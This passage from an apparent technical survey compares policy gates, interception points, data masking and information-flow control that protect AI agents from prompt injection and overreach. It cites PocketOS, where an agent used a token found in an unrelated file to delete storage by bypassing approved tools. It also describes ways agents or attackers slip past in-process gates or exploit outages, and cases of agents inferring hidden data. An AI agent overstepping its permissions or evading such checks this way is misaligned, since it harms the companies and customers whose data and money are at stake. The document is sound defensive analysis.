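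The result is good evidence against relying on a reviewer at the end of the process, but the trial didn't include a second model that checks each call before it runs.

### How far to trust these results

Millstone and colleagues have a commercial interest in gates, although they published a detailed account of their failures and prepared the transcripts for release. The mock systems held invented records and left out complications such as rich text. A fault in one mock affected 116 runs in the main comparison, mostly by making a filter too broad. Excluding those runs changes the estimated reduction from 41.2 to 40.5 points. Models judged whether the work was done, and no human reviewed the cases where they disagreed.

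The choice of tasks matters more. Millstone and colleagues designed the tasks to require policy decisions, and they expected the gate to pass a call unchanged in only five of the 71. Most calls in ordinary office work would presumably be harmless, so the trial can't show how often a gate would interrupt a normal day's work, which is probably what a company would most like to know before installing one.

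The experiment by Reddy and colleagues is useful because none of them works for a company that sells gates. In their benchmark, an agent handles requests for an airline using tools that accept any well-formed call, even one that breaks the airline's rules. Four simple gates raised the success rate of GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model, from 29.6% to 42.0%. A repeat with new random seeds gave almost the same gain. With GPT-5.2, the rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but they ran that test only once.

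Success rose in this experiment but fulfilled tasks fell in the other, largely because of how they were scored. The airline benchmark checks whether the database is correct at the end, so an agent can still succeed when a gate stops it from making a forbidden cancellation. In one task, the customer lies to get a cancellation. The gated agents handled it correctly in all 16 runs, and the other agents in at most one of 16, because the gate checked the booking rather than relying on what the customer said.

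The gates gave no benefit in a retail test where the tools already refused forbidden requests. A shop whose payment system enforces its refund rules properly may gain little from a gate that repeats them.

### When the policy is wrong

A gate enforces a mistaken policy as consistently as a correct one. This is probably the most serious objection to relying on gates, and Reddy and colleagues provide the clearest evidence for it. Their gate for cancellations blocked 161 calls, all correctly. Their gate for baggage charges was just as consistent, but it contained a bad rule, and 40 of the 42 calls it blocked were legitimate.

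Even a vendor's example policy can contain a small error. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* describes a refund tool that should allow refunds of $500 or less, but its sample policy permits only amounts under $500, so it would deny a refund of exactly $500.

Errors of this kind come to light when somebody who should have got a refund complains. A rule that is too loose or missing is more dangerous. If the shop's owner policy doesn't cover disputed orders, the gate will keep approving refunds on them, and its record of each decision will look in order. *Agenra* states that a monitor cannot enforce a rule that the policy doesn't contain. Cedar's security guide leaves it to developers to understand and reduce the risk of a badly designed policy.

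Millstone and colleagues accept the objection, but reply that their gate enforces the written limit and lets people inspect its effects, and that a human remains responsible for choosing the right limit. Software can find rules that contradict each other or can never apply, but it can't determine whether a valid rule is what the company wanted. Their production system shows policy writers what a policy would affect before it takes effect, and they recommend that only designated people set the owner's limits, subject to review.

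A gate can enforce a wrong rule, but a rule in a prompt can be just as wrong, and the model may also ignore it. A faulty rule in a gate fails the same way each time, so Reddy and colleagues could count the baggage gate's mistakes and identify the rule that needed fixing. That consistency also means that anyone who finds a gap in a rule can keep using it until somebody closes it.

Writing policies also takes more work as the number of different tasks grows. An owner can set a general limit on refunds once, but nobody will write new rules by hand for every complaint. *Trident* (2026) gives this job to a separate model, which writes a policy for each task from the user's request, the company's general policy and the tool descriptions. This model never sees customer records, tool results or the agent's proposals, so text planted in a record can't influence the rules. It can still misunderstand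 the request, and if a task needs something its policy doesn't cover, the user may have to review a change to the policy.

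## Where the gate and the backend checks should sit

Even a well-written policy has no effect on a call that never reaches the gate. Where a company intercepts its agents' calls also determines how much information the policy can use to judge each one.

An interception point is where software catches a proposed call and sends it to a policy decision point, the service that compares the call with the written policy and returns a decision. One policy decision point can serve several interception points, which is useful for a company that runs both a support agent it wrote and a finance agent it bought.

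### Four places to catch a call

Shaw compares four common interception points. The closest to the model is a wrapper, which is code that a developer puts around each tool function inside the agent's own process (the running program and its memory). When the online shop's support agent calls "refund, order 118, $40", the wrapper has access to the tool's name, its definition and every argument, but not the network address the request will go to. It also covers only the functions that somebody remembered to wrap. The agent's developers install and control the wrapper, and they are also the people who most want the agent to succeed.

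A gateway in front of an MCP server receives the same tool name and arguments, and a security team can run it without changing the agent's code. The gateway in Shaw's system takes the caller's identity from its own configuration, so it may not be able to tell apart two people whose agents share a connection. It also misses anything that bypasses the server, such as a command that contacts the backend directly.

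A network proxy, or egress proxy, handles web requests as they leave the agent's machine. It suits agents whose code the company doesn't control, and the company's network team usually runs it. The proxy receives the request's destination and, in the system Shaw tested, the main fields of its contents, but not the tool's definition. Somebody therefore has to work out in advance that a request to the payment provider with an amount of 4000 means a refund of $40. The proxy also misses actions that don't use the network, such as deleting a file on the agent's machine.

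A hook is a program that a coding agent runs before each tool call. It receives the tool's name and input as the agent reports them, including the file path or web address when the agent uses its built-in tools. The company chooses what the hook checks, but the agent's vendor decides when the hook runs and what information it gets. A hook can inspect a terminal command before it starts, but cannot control the command's side effects after allowing it.

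The deletion at PocketOS shows how these options differ. The agent found a token in an unrelated file and sent its request straight to Railway. Neither a wrapper around the agent's approved tools nor a gateway in front of Railway's MCP server would have caught the request. A proxy would have received it, and a hook would have received the command that sent it. Either could have stopped the deletion, but only with a rule about deleting storage. A list of permitted destinations probably wouldn't have helped, because the agent presumably had good reasons to contact Railway.

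### One policy at four points

A company with several interception points needs its policy to apply in the same way at each of them. In November 2026, Shaw tested this on Oathpost, a system Shaw built in which all four points (the gateway, proxy, hook and wrapper) consult one policy decision point. The main test set had 1,540 made-up calls, most of them generated to cover awkward inputs. Shaw sent each call through the gateway, proxy and hook wherever they could pass on everything the policy needed to judge it, and compared the results with those for the same call in the form the wrapper would send.

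In all 1,865 comparisons, the decision, the reasons for it and any changes to the arguments matched the baseline. Testing also found a defect: one interception point did not check calls against the policy. The table shows how many calls each point could not handle and how long a decision took.

| Interception point | Calls it could not carry | Of these, due to the component itself | Median time per decision |
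|---|---|---|---|
| Wrapper | Baseline | Baseline | 39.5 ms |
| Hook | 1,188 (77%) | 331 | 43.9 ms |
| Network proxy | 367 (24%) | 367 | 54.7 ms |
| MCP gateway | 1,195 (78%) | 317 | 91.8 ms |

Most of the gaps recorded for the hook and the gateway arose because the tests didn't use everything these components can do. For example, the gateway can read information about who delegated a task, but the tests never sent it any. The components' own limits caused each of the three points to miss between 21% and 24% of the calls. These shares depend on the mix of test calls, more than half of which concerned network destinations. A shop whose policy is mostly about refund amounts would miss a much smaller share.

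The kinds of rule each point could handle matter more than the totals. All three points handled nearly every test of limits on arguments, such as a maximum refund. The proxy could handle 831 of the 859 tests about destinations, while the gateway and the hook, as used in the tests, could handle three each. Rules about whom the agent is acting for had the worst results overall. Of 336 such tests, the gateway and the proxy could handle eight each and the hook 14. These rules come closest to task authority, so a company that relies on them should be especially careful about where it checks them.

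The study doesn't show that a wrapper could handle all the checks, because Shaw's baseline sent requests directly to the policy decision point without running the wrapper code that a real agent would use.

Missing information can also make a rule ineffective without causing an error. If a call arrived without a destination, Oathpost treated rules about destinations as not applicable and allowed the call. Suppose the shop permits its agent to send customer data only to its email provider, but enforces this at a gateway that has no information about destinations. The rule would never block anything, though anyone who read the decision record would see that it hadn't applied. Shaw advises companies to check, for each interception point, that every rule they rely on can take effect there.

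Lost arguments are just as easy to overlook. Shaw broke the interception points so that they dropped a call's arguments before asking for a decision. In 97 of the 217 affected tests, the decision stayed the same because no rule that mattered to it depended on the missing arguments. Only comparing the original call with the request sent to the policy decision point revealed the fault. The shop could run for months with a gateway that drops the currency of each refund, and discover this only after somebody adds a rule about currencies.

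The measured times include sending the request to the policy decision point and writing a database record, all on one laptop. At the slowest placement, ten calls would add about 0.9 seconds to a task. That is unlikely to bother a customer already waiting for a language model to answer, so speed seems a weak reason to choose one placement over another.

One person designed the system, the tests and the faults, and Shaw does not claim that other products behave the same way. All four points also shared one policy decision point, which made agreement easier. A company that buys separate gates from several vendors cannot assume they will agree. In June 2026 Microsoft published the Agent Control Specification, an open format meant to let one policy work across different agent frameworks. In it, "interception point" means one of eight moments in an agent's run, such as just before a model call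 or just after a tool call, rather than a place in a network.

### When no decision comes back

A policy decision point can crash or become unreachable. Oathpost also deliberately withholds its decision if the two policy engines it runs side by side disagree about which rules a call breaks. The interception point then has to handle the call without a decision. A fail-closed gate refuses the call, and a fail-open gate lets it through.

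Suppose the shop's gate can't get decisions for 0.1% of the year, or about nine hours, and its agent issues 200 refunds a day. If the gate fails closed, about 73 refunds a year wait for the service to recover or for staff to handle them. If it fails open, those 73 refunds go through unchecked. Most would have been fine, so failing open looks cheaper on average.

The average is misleading, though, because it assumes that outages are unrelated to attacks. An attacker who can cause or notice an outage can act while nothing is being checked. The possible loss then depends on the payment system's own limits, if it has any. The harm from failing closed is easier to predict. It can still be serious if many agents share one policy decision point, since they would all stop at once and staff would need another way to do the work. OpenAI warns that brittle controls can push users towards less governed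 systems, which is a risk of refusing too much.

A company can set different outage behaviour for different actions. The shop could let its agent look up opening hours during an outage but still refuse refunds. It should also refuse reads of customer records because, as OpenAI points out, a disclosure can't always be undone, even if nothing in the system changed. Oathpost sets this behaviour by role, not by action, so the shop would need separate roles for the two kinds of work.

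Defaults are worth checking before anyone relies on them. By default, Oathpost fails open with an alert, even for roles whose rules it otherwise enforces. Shaw recommends failing closed for all of those roles.

A product can handle policy errors safely and still handle a missing policy badly. According to Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries*, a page about its Agent Governance Toolkit, the toolkit refuses a call if an error occurs while it evaluates the policy. But if a developer forgets to load any policy, the toolkit allows everything, and a dashboard may still label the agent "governed". Microsoft recommends a strict mode that requires an explicit rule for each permitted action.

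### A gate inside the agent's process

The Agent Governance Toolkit is also central to a dispute about wrappers. The toolkit is open source, and its policy engine usually runs as a library inside the agent's process. Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026) argues that this makes it easy to adopt. The toolkit attaches to extension points that popular agent frameworks already provide, so developers can add it with a few lines of configuration instead of rewriting their agents. Ease of adoption matters because a check that takes an afternoon to install will probably end up on more agents than one that needs new infrastructure.

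Microsoft also argues that the overhead is low, since 99% of policy evaluations take less than 0.1 milliseconds. That figure covers only the time to evaluate the rules. Microsoft says this is the full overhead for a single agent in a single process, but it expects 5 to 50 milliseconds when agents on different machines send each other messages. The wrapper's 39.5 milliseconds in Oathpost included a request to another service and a database write, so it isn't directly comparable to Microsoft's 0.1 milliseconds.

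*AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) objects to putting the gate in the agent's process, because the gate then shares a trust boundary with the agent it is supposed to control. Any code in that process could change the policy in memory, skip the check or call a tool directly. A permitted tool may also start another program, and checking the tool's arguments doesn't control what that program does. The paper proposes a separate component, also called AgentKernel, that controls the only route to models, tools and storage.

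Microsoft concedes most of the technical point. On its limitations page, it describes the toolkit as application middleware that doesn't provide the isolation an operating system does, and recommends combining it with containers and network rules. The remaining dispute is over how useful a gate is if something in the same process could bypass it.

Whether an attacker can bypass a wrapper depends largely on what the agent can run. The shop's support agent produces text, which its harness turns into calls to three fixed functions. An attacker who fully controls that text still can't alter the harness's memory, so prompt injection couldn't bypass a wrapper around all three functions. The objection of Zou and colleagues applies fully to an agent that writes code and runs it in the same process as the harness. It also applies to any agent whose developers have installed a malicious software package.

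Microsoft's toolkit, too, can run the policy engine outside the agent's process, in a separate container called a sidecar, according to *Agent Governance Toolkit*, a Microsoft blog post (mosiddi, 2026). This protects the rules from the agent's code, but it doesn't force that code to request a decision. If the agent's process still holds the payment credential and can connect to the payment system, it can issue a refund without consulting the sidecar.

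Zou and colleagues rely on the same condition. They say AgentKernel can't be bypassed because the agent has no credentials or direct connections of its own, and that this holds even if a company embeds AgentKernel in the agent's software. The embedded version seems open to their own objection, unless something keeps the credentials out of the memory it shares with the agent. They are promoting a competing design, and their comparison with other products is based on their own reading of public documentation. They suggest running Microsoft's toolkit on top of AgentKernel, which would keep the toolkit's policies and add a boundary that is harder to cross.

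### What to check at the gate and what to check at the backend

Every refund an agent issues must go through the payment system, whichever route the request takes, so a check in that backend covers calls that every interception point has missed. Its weakness is that a backend usually has only the credential and the request. Microsoft gives the example of a Slack token that an agent can safely use to post a meeting summary. The token becomes dangerous once the agent has read a confidential document, but Slack receives the same valid token in both cases.

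A gate can have the missing context. Under the Agent Control Specification, the program that runs the agent sends a description of the situation with every check. The description can include earlier tool calls, the sensitivity of the data handled so far and any approvals, so the policy can refuse the Slack message. However, the gate depends on that program to describe the situation correctly, and it checks only the calls that reach it.

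The PocketOS deletion and the invoice agent's subscription renewal call for different checks. Railway's new 48-hour delay on direct deletions applies to every caller and every route, and Railway could write it without knowing the agent's assignment. No rule of that kind would have stopped the renewal. Stopping it would have required a gate with information about the task.

This suggests that the backend should enforce rules that apply to every caller, for example that a refund can't exceed the original charge and that nobody can refund the same payment twice. Many payment systems already do this, and the retail test by Reddy and colleagues suggests that a gate needn't repeat these checks. The gate should enforce rules that depend on the agent, its task or what has happened so far, such as a rule that this agent may refund only order 118.

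Some limits are important enough to enforce in both the gate and the backend. OpenAI recommends estimating an agent's "maximum completed effect", the most consequential result it can produce before it needs another independent decision. If the shop's gate caps each refund at $100 but doesn't count them, 50 refunds could cost $5,000 without another decision. If the payment system capped the agent's refunds at $1,000 a day, the agent couldn't exceed that even if it got around the gate. The payment system would need to recognise the agent's refunds, which is another reason to give the agent its own credential.

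A company can also use the backend to make the gate hard to avoid. If only the gate holds the payment credential, a request that skips the gate arrives without one and the payment system refuses it. This is probably the best arrangement for payments, but it makes the gate a valuable target because the gate holds credentials for many systems. If the gate goes down, the company can't fail open, because nothing else can connect. The arrangement also fails if an old credential is still available elsewhere, as one was at PocketOS.

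### Controls close to the effect

OpenAI's guide sums up much of this in one rule, that controls should sit as close as possible to the effects they limit. For example, payment systems should enforce spending limits, and controls on outgoing traffic should keep sensitive data from reaching unapproved destinations. The guide lists five layers of control and warns that no single layer can establish that an action is safe. The last column applies the layers to the shop.

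| Layer | Purpose | At the online shop |
|---|---|---|
| Model and orchestration | Guide planning and request escalation | Instructions to ask a manager about unclear refunds |
| Agent and tool boundary | Check the action against the task | A gate that permits a refund only on order 118 |
| Resource and destination boundary | Enforce limits near the affected system or data | A payment system that caps refunds per day |
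| Runtime and network boundary | Restrict what the agent can run and reach | A proxy that blocks unknown web addresses |
| Detection and response | Find unsafe activity and allow intervention | An alert on unusual refunds and a way to stop the agent |

Where a control should sit depends on the effect the company wants to prevent. A control on refunds belongs in the payment system, while a control on leaks belongs wherever the data leaves the company, which may be far from the CRM system that supplied it. In ForcedLeak, for example, the agent had permission to search the records, and the harm came from sending them elsewhere.

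The rule is less helpful for the subscription renewal. Placing a control close to what it protects makes it harder to bypass but doesn't give it any information about the task, so the company still needs a check between the agent and its tools.

OpenAI also recommends testing both the intended route through a control and plausible ways around it. For the shop, that would mean trying to issue a refund without going through the gate, using each credential the agent can reach.

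### What AWS and Microsoft offer

A company no longer has to build a gate itself. AWS made one generally available on 3 March 2026 (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). It sits outside the agent's code, in a gateway between the agent and its tools, and security staff can change its rules without changing the agent. Customers can write policies in Cedar or describe them in plain English for the service to translate (AWS product documentation, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*). Automated reasoning then checks for rules that are too permissive, too restrictive or impossible to satisfy.

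AWS calls the gateway a checkpoint that the model can't bypass, but also says that enforcement covers the tool traffic routed through the gateway. The first claim is therefore true only if the company has closed the other routes to the tools.

The rules can use the user's identity and the tool's arguments. According to AWS, each policy depends only on the request and the information supplied with it, so a limit on refunds per day needs a running count from somewhere else.

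AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes a trial mode that may be the most useful feature for a cautious company. The service evaluates a new rule on real traffic without enforcing it and counts the requests for which the rule would have changed the decision. A company can therefore measure how often a gate would interrupt its own agents' ordinary work before it blocks any calls, which the experiment by Millstone and colleagues couldn't show. A trial of a few weeks may still miss legitimate calls that occur only at the end of the year. A separate log-only setting applies to the whole set of policies, and while it is on, even rules marked as active can't block anything.

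Microsoft's toolkit was still a public preview in April 2026. Besides the library, it offers a gate between an MCP client and its servers because, according to Microsoft, MCP has no built-in point for checking a call against a policy. The gate checked each call separately, so it couldn't prevent the combinations behind Willison's trifecta. Microsoft planned rules about sequences of calls, and the specification it published in June at least allows policy decisions to depend on earlier calls.

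In December 2026, AWS previewed separate identities for agents, dollar limits on model spending, and further rule checks, according to KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight*. Of these, separate identities could help most with backend checks such as a daily cap on the agent's refunds.

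## Limiting what an agent learns from customer records

A daily cap on refunds limits how much money a company can lose, but there is no similar limit for customer data, because a single disclosure can be enough to cause harm and can't be undone. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. If a person must approve each reply, the agent can't send a bad one by itself. But it has already read the sensitive records before anyone reviews the reply, and it may disclose them by another route that needs no approval. OpenAI therefore advises limiting what such an agent can read as well as what it can send.

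What an agent reads also affects what it does next, because every result is added to the model's input. Millstone and colleagues contrast this with a person, who opens a record on a screen and decides what to take from it. An agent can collect every record it has access to, as SalesBleed showed. Withholding a whole record would protect the secret in it but often make the task impossible, so a gate needs ways to return only part of a record.

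### Filtering, removal and masking

Suppose a customer named Ana Ruiz placed order 118. The table shows her CRM record and the version a gate might pass to the support agent.

| Field | In the CRM system | What the agent receives |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Ana Ruiz | Ana Ruiz |
| Phone | 555-0142 | ending 0142 |
| Order | 118, paid twice | 118, paid twice |
| Likelihood of leaving | 72% | (field removed) |
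| Staff note | Refund due. Courier left the parcel with her neighbour Ben Cole, ben@example.com, who is in hospital until Friday. | Refund due. Courier left the parcel with her neighbour Ben Cole, [email], who is in hospital until Friday. |

Row filtering determines which records the agent receives. If the agent may read only the records of customers assigned to its manager's team, and Ana is assigned to another team, the agent gets nothing from this table. The gate can add that condition to the query, so other teams' records never leave the CRM system. It can also remove those records from the response, which works with any backend.

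Field removal deletes whole fields, in this example the likelihood of leaving, from the records that remain. Millstone and colleagues' gate keeps only the fields on a list, so a new field in the CRM system stays hidden until someone adds it to the list.

Masking replaces all or part of a value, as with Ana's phone number. Pattern masking does this in free text by searching for strings with a known form, such as email addresses or passwords. It masked Ben's address in the staff note but not the mention of his hospital stay, which has no fixed form.

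The gate has to filter rows before it removes fields, because the filter may depend on a field that the agent isn't allowed to see.

### What each control added

Millstone and colleagues tested these controls by adding them one at a time to an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agent's prompt included data-handling rules throughout. "Record controls" are refusing calls, narrowing queries and filtering rows. A run counts as protected if no protected data reached the model or the answer and no forbidden change went through.

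| Controls in force | Protected runs | Tasks fulfilled | Safe and useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record controls | 46.7% | 75.1% | 21.8% |
| Plus field removal | 69.4% | 70.0% | 37.6% |
| Plus masking and write guard | 88.6% | 65.7% | 51.9% |
| Plus pattern masking | 100.0% | 66.2% | 63.0% |

Record controls alone failed in more than half of the runs because they could not protect a sensitive field inside a record that the agent was allowed to read. Removing fields kept protected notes from the agent. Masking hid email addresses in a staff directory, and pattern masking hid passwords and similar secrets in text that the agent still needed. The experiment added masking in the same step as the write guard, which stops the agent from changing certain fields, so their effects can't be separated.

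With each scenario weighted equally, as in the main comparison, field removal prevented failures in another 9.9% of runs, masking and the write guard together in 7.8%, and pattern masking in 11.5%. The confidence intervals are wide, running from 0.3 to 16.7 points for masking and the write guard.

Hiding data probably caused the fall in fulfilled tasks from 75.1% to 66.2%. The gate could already refuse calls in the first row, so refusals don't obviously explain the fall. Pattern masking doesn't seem to have reduced the share of fulfilled tasks, perhaps because few tasks require an agent to read out a password.

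The 100% in the last row was measured on this test and may not hold for other records. Millstone and colleagues describe pattern masking as best effort because a pattern finds only the kinds of text that somebody anticipated. If a shop's staff write card numbers with dots between the digits, for example, the shop would need a pattern for that format too.

### Removing a value and proving that nothing reveals it

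When a gate removes a field, the value is absent from that response. Noninterference is a much stronger property, which holds if changing a secret would change nothing that the people it is kept from can observe. To test it for Ana's likelihood of leaving, the shop could run the same agent on two copies of the CRM that differ only in that score. If the score causes a difference in the number of search results or the wording of an email, information about it has leaked, even if "72%" never appears.

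Millstone and colleagues don't claim noninterference, because agents in their trial could still infer protected information. In four of the 1,065 runs with the full gate, including two in the main comparison, the agent inferred a protected email address that had never reached the model and gave it in its final answer, in some cases while explaining why it wouldn't disclose the address. In another run, an agent learned something about a hidden field from the number of records that matched its searches. The automatic checks passed that run because no protected value appeared in it, and the two judging models disagreed about how much it had revealed.

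Researchers have known about this problem in statistical databases since at least the 1970s. A database that releases only totals can still reveal one person's salary to someone who obtains the total with and without that person. Known defences include rounding the counts, refusing to report on very small groups and limiting how many related queries one user can make. Millstone and colleagues tested none of these defences. They point out that banning all searches by hidden fields would disable legitimate row filters that depend on those fields.

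Removing a field from a customer record protects it less if the agent can guess it from the fields that remain. Removing a random password comes close to keeping it secret, because nobody can work it out from the customer's name, but removing a work email address may achieve very little, because these addresses usually follow a convention.

### Labels that travel with the data

After filtering and masking have determined what enters the model's input, information-flow control (IFC) limits where that data can go. As Microsoft's *Information-flow control* explains, every piece of data carries an integrity label, which shows whether its source is trusted, and a confidentiality label, such as a list of people who may read it. Anything the agent derives from that data inherits its labels. Before each tool call, a policy engine outside the model checks the labels and allows the call, blocks it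 or refers it to a person.

The rule for combining labels is simple. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, give the example of one document that A, B and C may read and another that B, C and D may read. Only people on both lists may read a text based on both documents:

{A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

For integrity, a result is untrusted if any of its sources is.

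Kolluri and colleagues use two policies, which they say are enough for most practical cases. "Trusted action" permits a call only if no untrusted data influenced the decision to make it. "Permitted flow" lets data out only if every recipient may read it. An action such as a refund must satisfy the first policy. A tool that sends data out may satisfy either. Users can therefore still deliberately share confidential data, but text planted by a stranger can't make the agent share it.

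These checks address the lethal trifecta, in which an agent has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. In Microsoft's example, an agent that has read both a stranger's public GitHub issue and private code needs review before it can post publicly, while an agent that has worked only with public material doesn't.

Labels can be wrong. GitHub's server labels the contents of private repositories as trusted, which is reasonable if only colleagues can write there. The same scheme would be a mistake in a CRM system, where the records are private but strangers fill in some of the fields.

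A more basic objection is that language models are harder to trace than ordinary software, where engineers can often tell which inputs affected which output. According to *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025), nobody can yet do this precisely for a language model, so the only safe assumption is that its output carries the labels of all its inputs. After an agent reads one untrusted email, everything it writes counts as untrusted, including text unrelated to the email. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, prove that further reading cannot make the agent's output trusted again, because under these rules labels can only become stricter. A support agent that opens one web page could lose the ability to issue refunds for the rest of the session.

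### CaMeL and FIDES

Two designs from 2025 keep untrusted data away from the model that makes decisions. Both build on the "dual LLM" pattern that Willison proposed in 2023.

In CaMeL, a system developed by Debenedetti and colleagues, a privileged model translates the user's request into a program before any untrusted data arrives. A second, quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, explain that the privileged model never receives the values that the program produces as it runs, so planted text can't change the program. CaMeL also records where each value came from and who may receive it, and checks this against each tool's own policy.

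An attacker can still supply the data that a fixed program uses. If the user asks the agent to pay an invoice, the agent may follow the right steps but take the bank account number from an attacker's document. CaMeL's tool policies can catch this, but only if somebody has written them correctly. Another limit, which Kolluri and colleagues note, is that the plan can't depend on what the tools return. That rules out requests like "do whatever is on today's to-do list".

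*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a more flexible system developed at Microsoft. FIDES hides a tool's result in a named variable only if reading the result would make the agent's labels stricter. The planning model can pass the variable to another tool without reading its contents, or have a quarantined model answer a question about them in a fixed format. It can also read the variable itself, but the agent is then subject to the restrictions of the stricter labels.

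Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, messaging, travel and banking tasks with planted attacks. With suitable policies, it stopped every attack. It completed 8% more tasks on average than a basic agent under the same policies when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used OpenAI's o1. But both agents were restricted by those policies. Kolluri and colleagues put the loss in completed tasks from such designs at up to 30% on AgentDojo, relative to an unrestricted agent.

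Prudentia's developers also think that comparison is unfair. A company that cares about security makes an ordinary agent ask a person before every consequential action, so the agent's high score includes a lot of human help. When they counted only tasks finished without human help, using o3-mini, the ordinary agent completed 24.3%, FIDES 50.1%, and Prudentia, their successor to FIDES, 59.1%. Prudentia tells the planning model about the labels and policies so that it can avoid plans the policy engine would block. Their objection seems fair for agents that work alone, though it matters less to a company with staff available to approve actions.

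These ideas have since reached products. Microsoft announced in *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (May 2026) that FIDES was available in its Agent Framework. It has also added experimental label checks to GitHub's command-line agent, but they don't yet cover every tool.

### What the newer systems cost

Girrens and Wang provide the clearest measurement of how much label checks reduce task completion, because they ran the same agent with the checks on and off. Their system, SPA, writes a complete plan before it calls any tool. It completed 29.0% of AgentDojo tasks with the checks on and 53.0% with them off. About half of the plans failed the checks, typically because they passed an untrusted result to a tool that required trusted input. Much ordinary office work consists of this, such as copying a date from a customer's email into a calendar.

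SPA's labels added little protection. With the checks off, only four of 949 attacks succeeded, and the checks stopped those four. Most of the safety apparently came from planning before reading. However, the attacks were a standard set that newer models often resist anyway, and the labels might have helped more against a determined attacker. Girrens and Wang also used a small model, GPT-5.4 nano, and a stronger one might complete more tasks under the same rules.

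*Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) used a current model, GPT-6.2 Sol, and extended label checks to agents that run their own commands. The system watches which files and websites a command reads, holds back its changes to files, and checks each network request before it is sent. On 17 office tasks, each run three times, Flowsh completed 88.2% when a person could approve blocked actions, and it needed 1.2 approvals per completed task. An agent in a loose sandbox that asked for approval of every action it couldn't guarantee to be safe completed 96.1%, but needed 6.7 approvals per completed task.

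When there was nobody to ask, Flowsh completed 58.8% of tasks, compared with 94.1% in the loose sandbox. For the security test, Kim and colleagues made the worst-case assumption that an attacker controls everything the model writes once planted text reaches it. Every attack then succeeded in the loose sandbox, and none succeeded against Flowsh. A model that plans better might close some of the 35-point gap by avoiding blocked actions, but not all of it, because the policy blocks the same actions whichever model proposes them.

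APPA is designed to recover some of the lost work. When a call fails a check, APPA gives the agent a list of permitted ways forward. One is to run the data through an approved tool that removes the sensitive parts. Another is to read the data in a separate branch of the conversation, which returns a short answer and leaves the main branch's labels unchanged. A person or an approved program can also authorise that one call.

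| System | Compared with | Tasks completed without the checks | With the checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPA | Same agent, checks off | 53.0% | 29.0% |
| Flowsh, approver available | Loose sandbox | 96.1% | 88.2% |
| Flowsh, no approver | Loose sandbox | 94.1% | 58.8% |
| APPA, corporate tasks | Permissive controls | 90.0–92.5% | 88–90% |

The tasks and models differ, so the table can't be used to rank the systems. Recovery evidently has a large effect on completion rates. With one of the models, APPA's rate fell to 35.0% without its suggested ways forward and to 56.5% without separate branches. No attacks succeeded in either case. The corporate tasks were designed to test this sort of recovery, so they probably make APPA look better than other tasks would. On a different benchmark, it completed between 64.2% and 76.7% of tasks.

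None of this amounts to noninterference either. Kravchenko and colleagues say so explicitly about their system, because it allows approved exceptions. Costa and colleagues prove a guarantee for FIDES that covers data flowing into an action's contents, but not everything an observer could infer from the agent's choice of action.

### A summary that mentions somebody else

Suppose Ana asks about order 118, and a manager tells the agent to email Ana a summary of her record. Ana should hear about the refund, and she presumably needs to know that her neighbour has the parcel, but she has no right to learn from the shop that Ben is in hospital.

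Suppose Ana's customer record contains a note about Ben that includes his email address and mentions a parcel and a hospital. Row filtering doesn't hide the note from an agent that is allowed to read Ana's record. Removing the note protects Ben but also removes the information about the parcel. Pattern masking hides Ben's email address but leaves the mention of the hospital.

Labels work better at first. Microsoft describes a similar case in which an agent handles the inbox of a user, Alex. The agent reads sales figures from Priya and a message from Marco, who isn't allowed to see the figures. A reply based on both emails may go only to people allowed to read both. That leaves only Alex ({Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}), so the agent can't send the reply to Marco on its own. At the shop, staff and Ana may read the order, while staff and Ben may read the facts about Ben. Only staff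 may read a summary based on both, so the policy engine stops the email.

The policy would also stop an email that never mentioned Ben, because the label depends on what the model read, not what it wrote. A common version of the policy has the opposite problem and allows emails that should be stopped. Microsoft's sample policy for a messaging tool allows any message that the agent wrote in a trusted context, even if the recipients aren't on the list of readers. If staff wrote everything in Ana's record and a manager requested the summary, the context is trusted, so the email could disclose her hospital stay to people who aren't on the list. The exception makes sense as a defence against planted instructions, but this disclosure doesn't involve any. For emails to customers, the shop should check the list of readers every time.

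A separate branch could pass on more of the useful information. It would read the note and return only whether a refund is due and one of a few fixed locations for the parcel, such as "depot" or "neighbour". Kravchenko and colleagues warn that a fixed format doesn't by itself make an answer safe to release, so somebody at the shop has to decide beforehand that customers may be told these two facts. The branch could also pick the wrong location, but it can't reveal the hospital stay this way because the form has no field for it. However, Ana learns only what the form's designer thought to include.

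SPA can remove a single offending item from what it displays to its user and show the rest. That would work for the manager's screen, but an email is sent through a tool, and SPA rejects the whole plan if a tool call involves a violation.

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) presents FlowSeal, a defence for personal assistants that is the closest match to Ana's case. It labels sensitive records by owner and intercepts every call that writes or shares something. When necessary, a model that can't read the agent's conversation compares the outgoing text with the protected records. FlowSeal could allow an email that says a neighbour has the parcel but block one that mentions the hospital. In tests, it let through at most 3.3% of protected items and completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best alternative. The comparison can still be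 wrong because a model makes it, and Shim and colleagues leave prompt injection to other defences.

FlowSeal also labels data by its source, and Ben's details came from Ana's record. A system that labelled the whole record as Ana's would treat Ben's details as hers and leave them unprotected. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists how finely to label a model's input among the unsolved problems. Microsoft's format for MCP can label each field separately, but the staff note is a single field about two people.

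The most useful change is probably to change the CRM system so that staff can enter Ben's details in a separate record linked to the delivery. An ordinary row filter can then keep those details from any agent that writes to Ana. The shop will still have years of old notes that mix details about different people. Until somebody separates these notes, an agent that emails customers shouldn't read them, and a member of staff should write any summary that depends on them.

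## Controlling what an agent writes to a ledger

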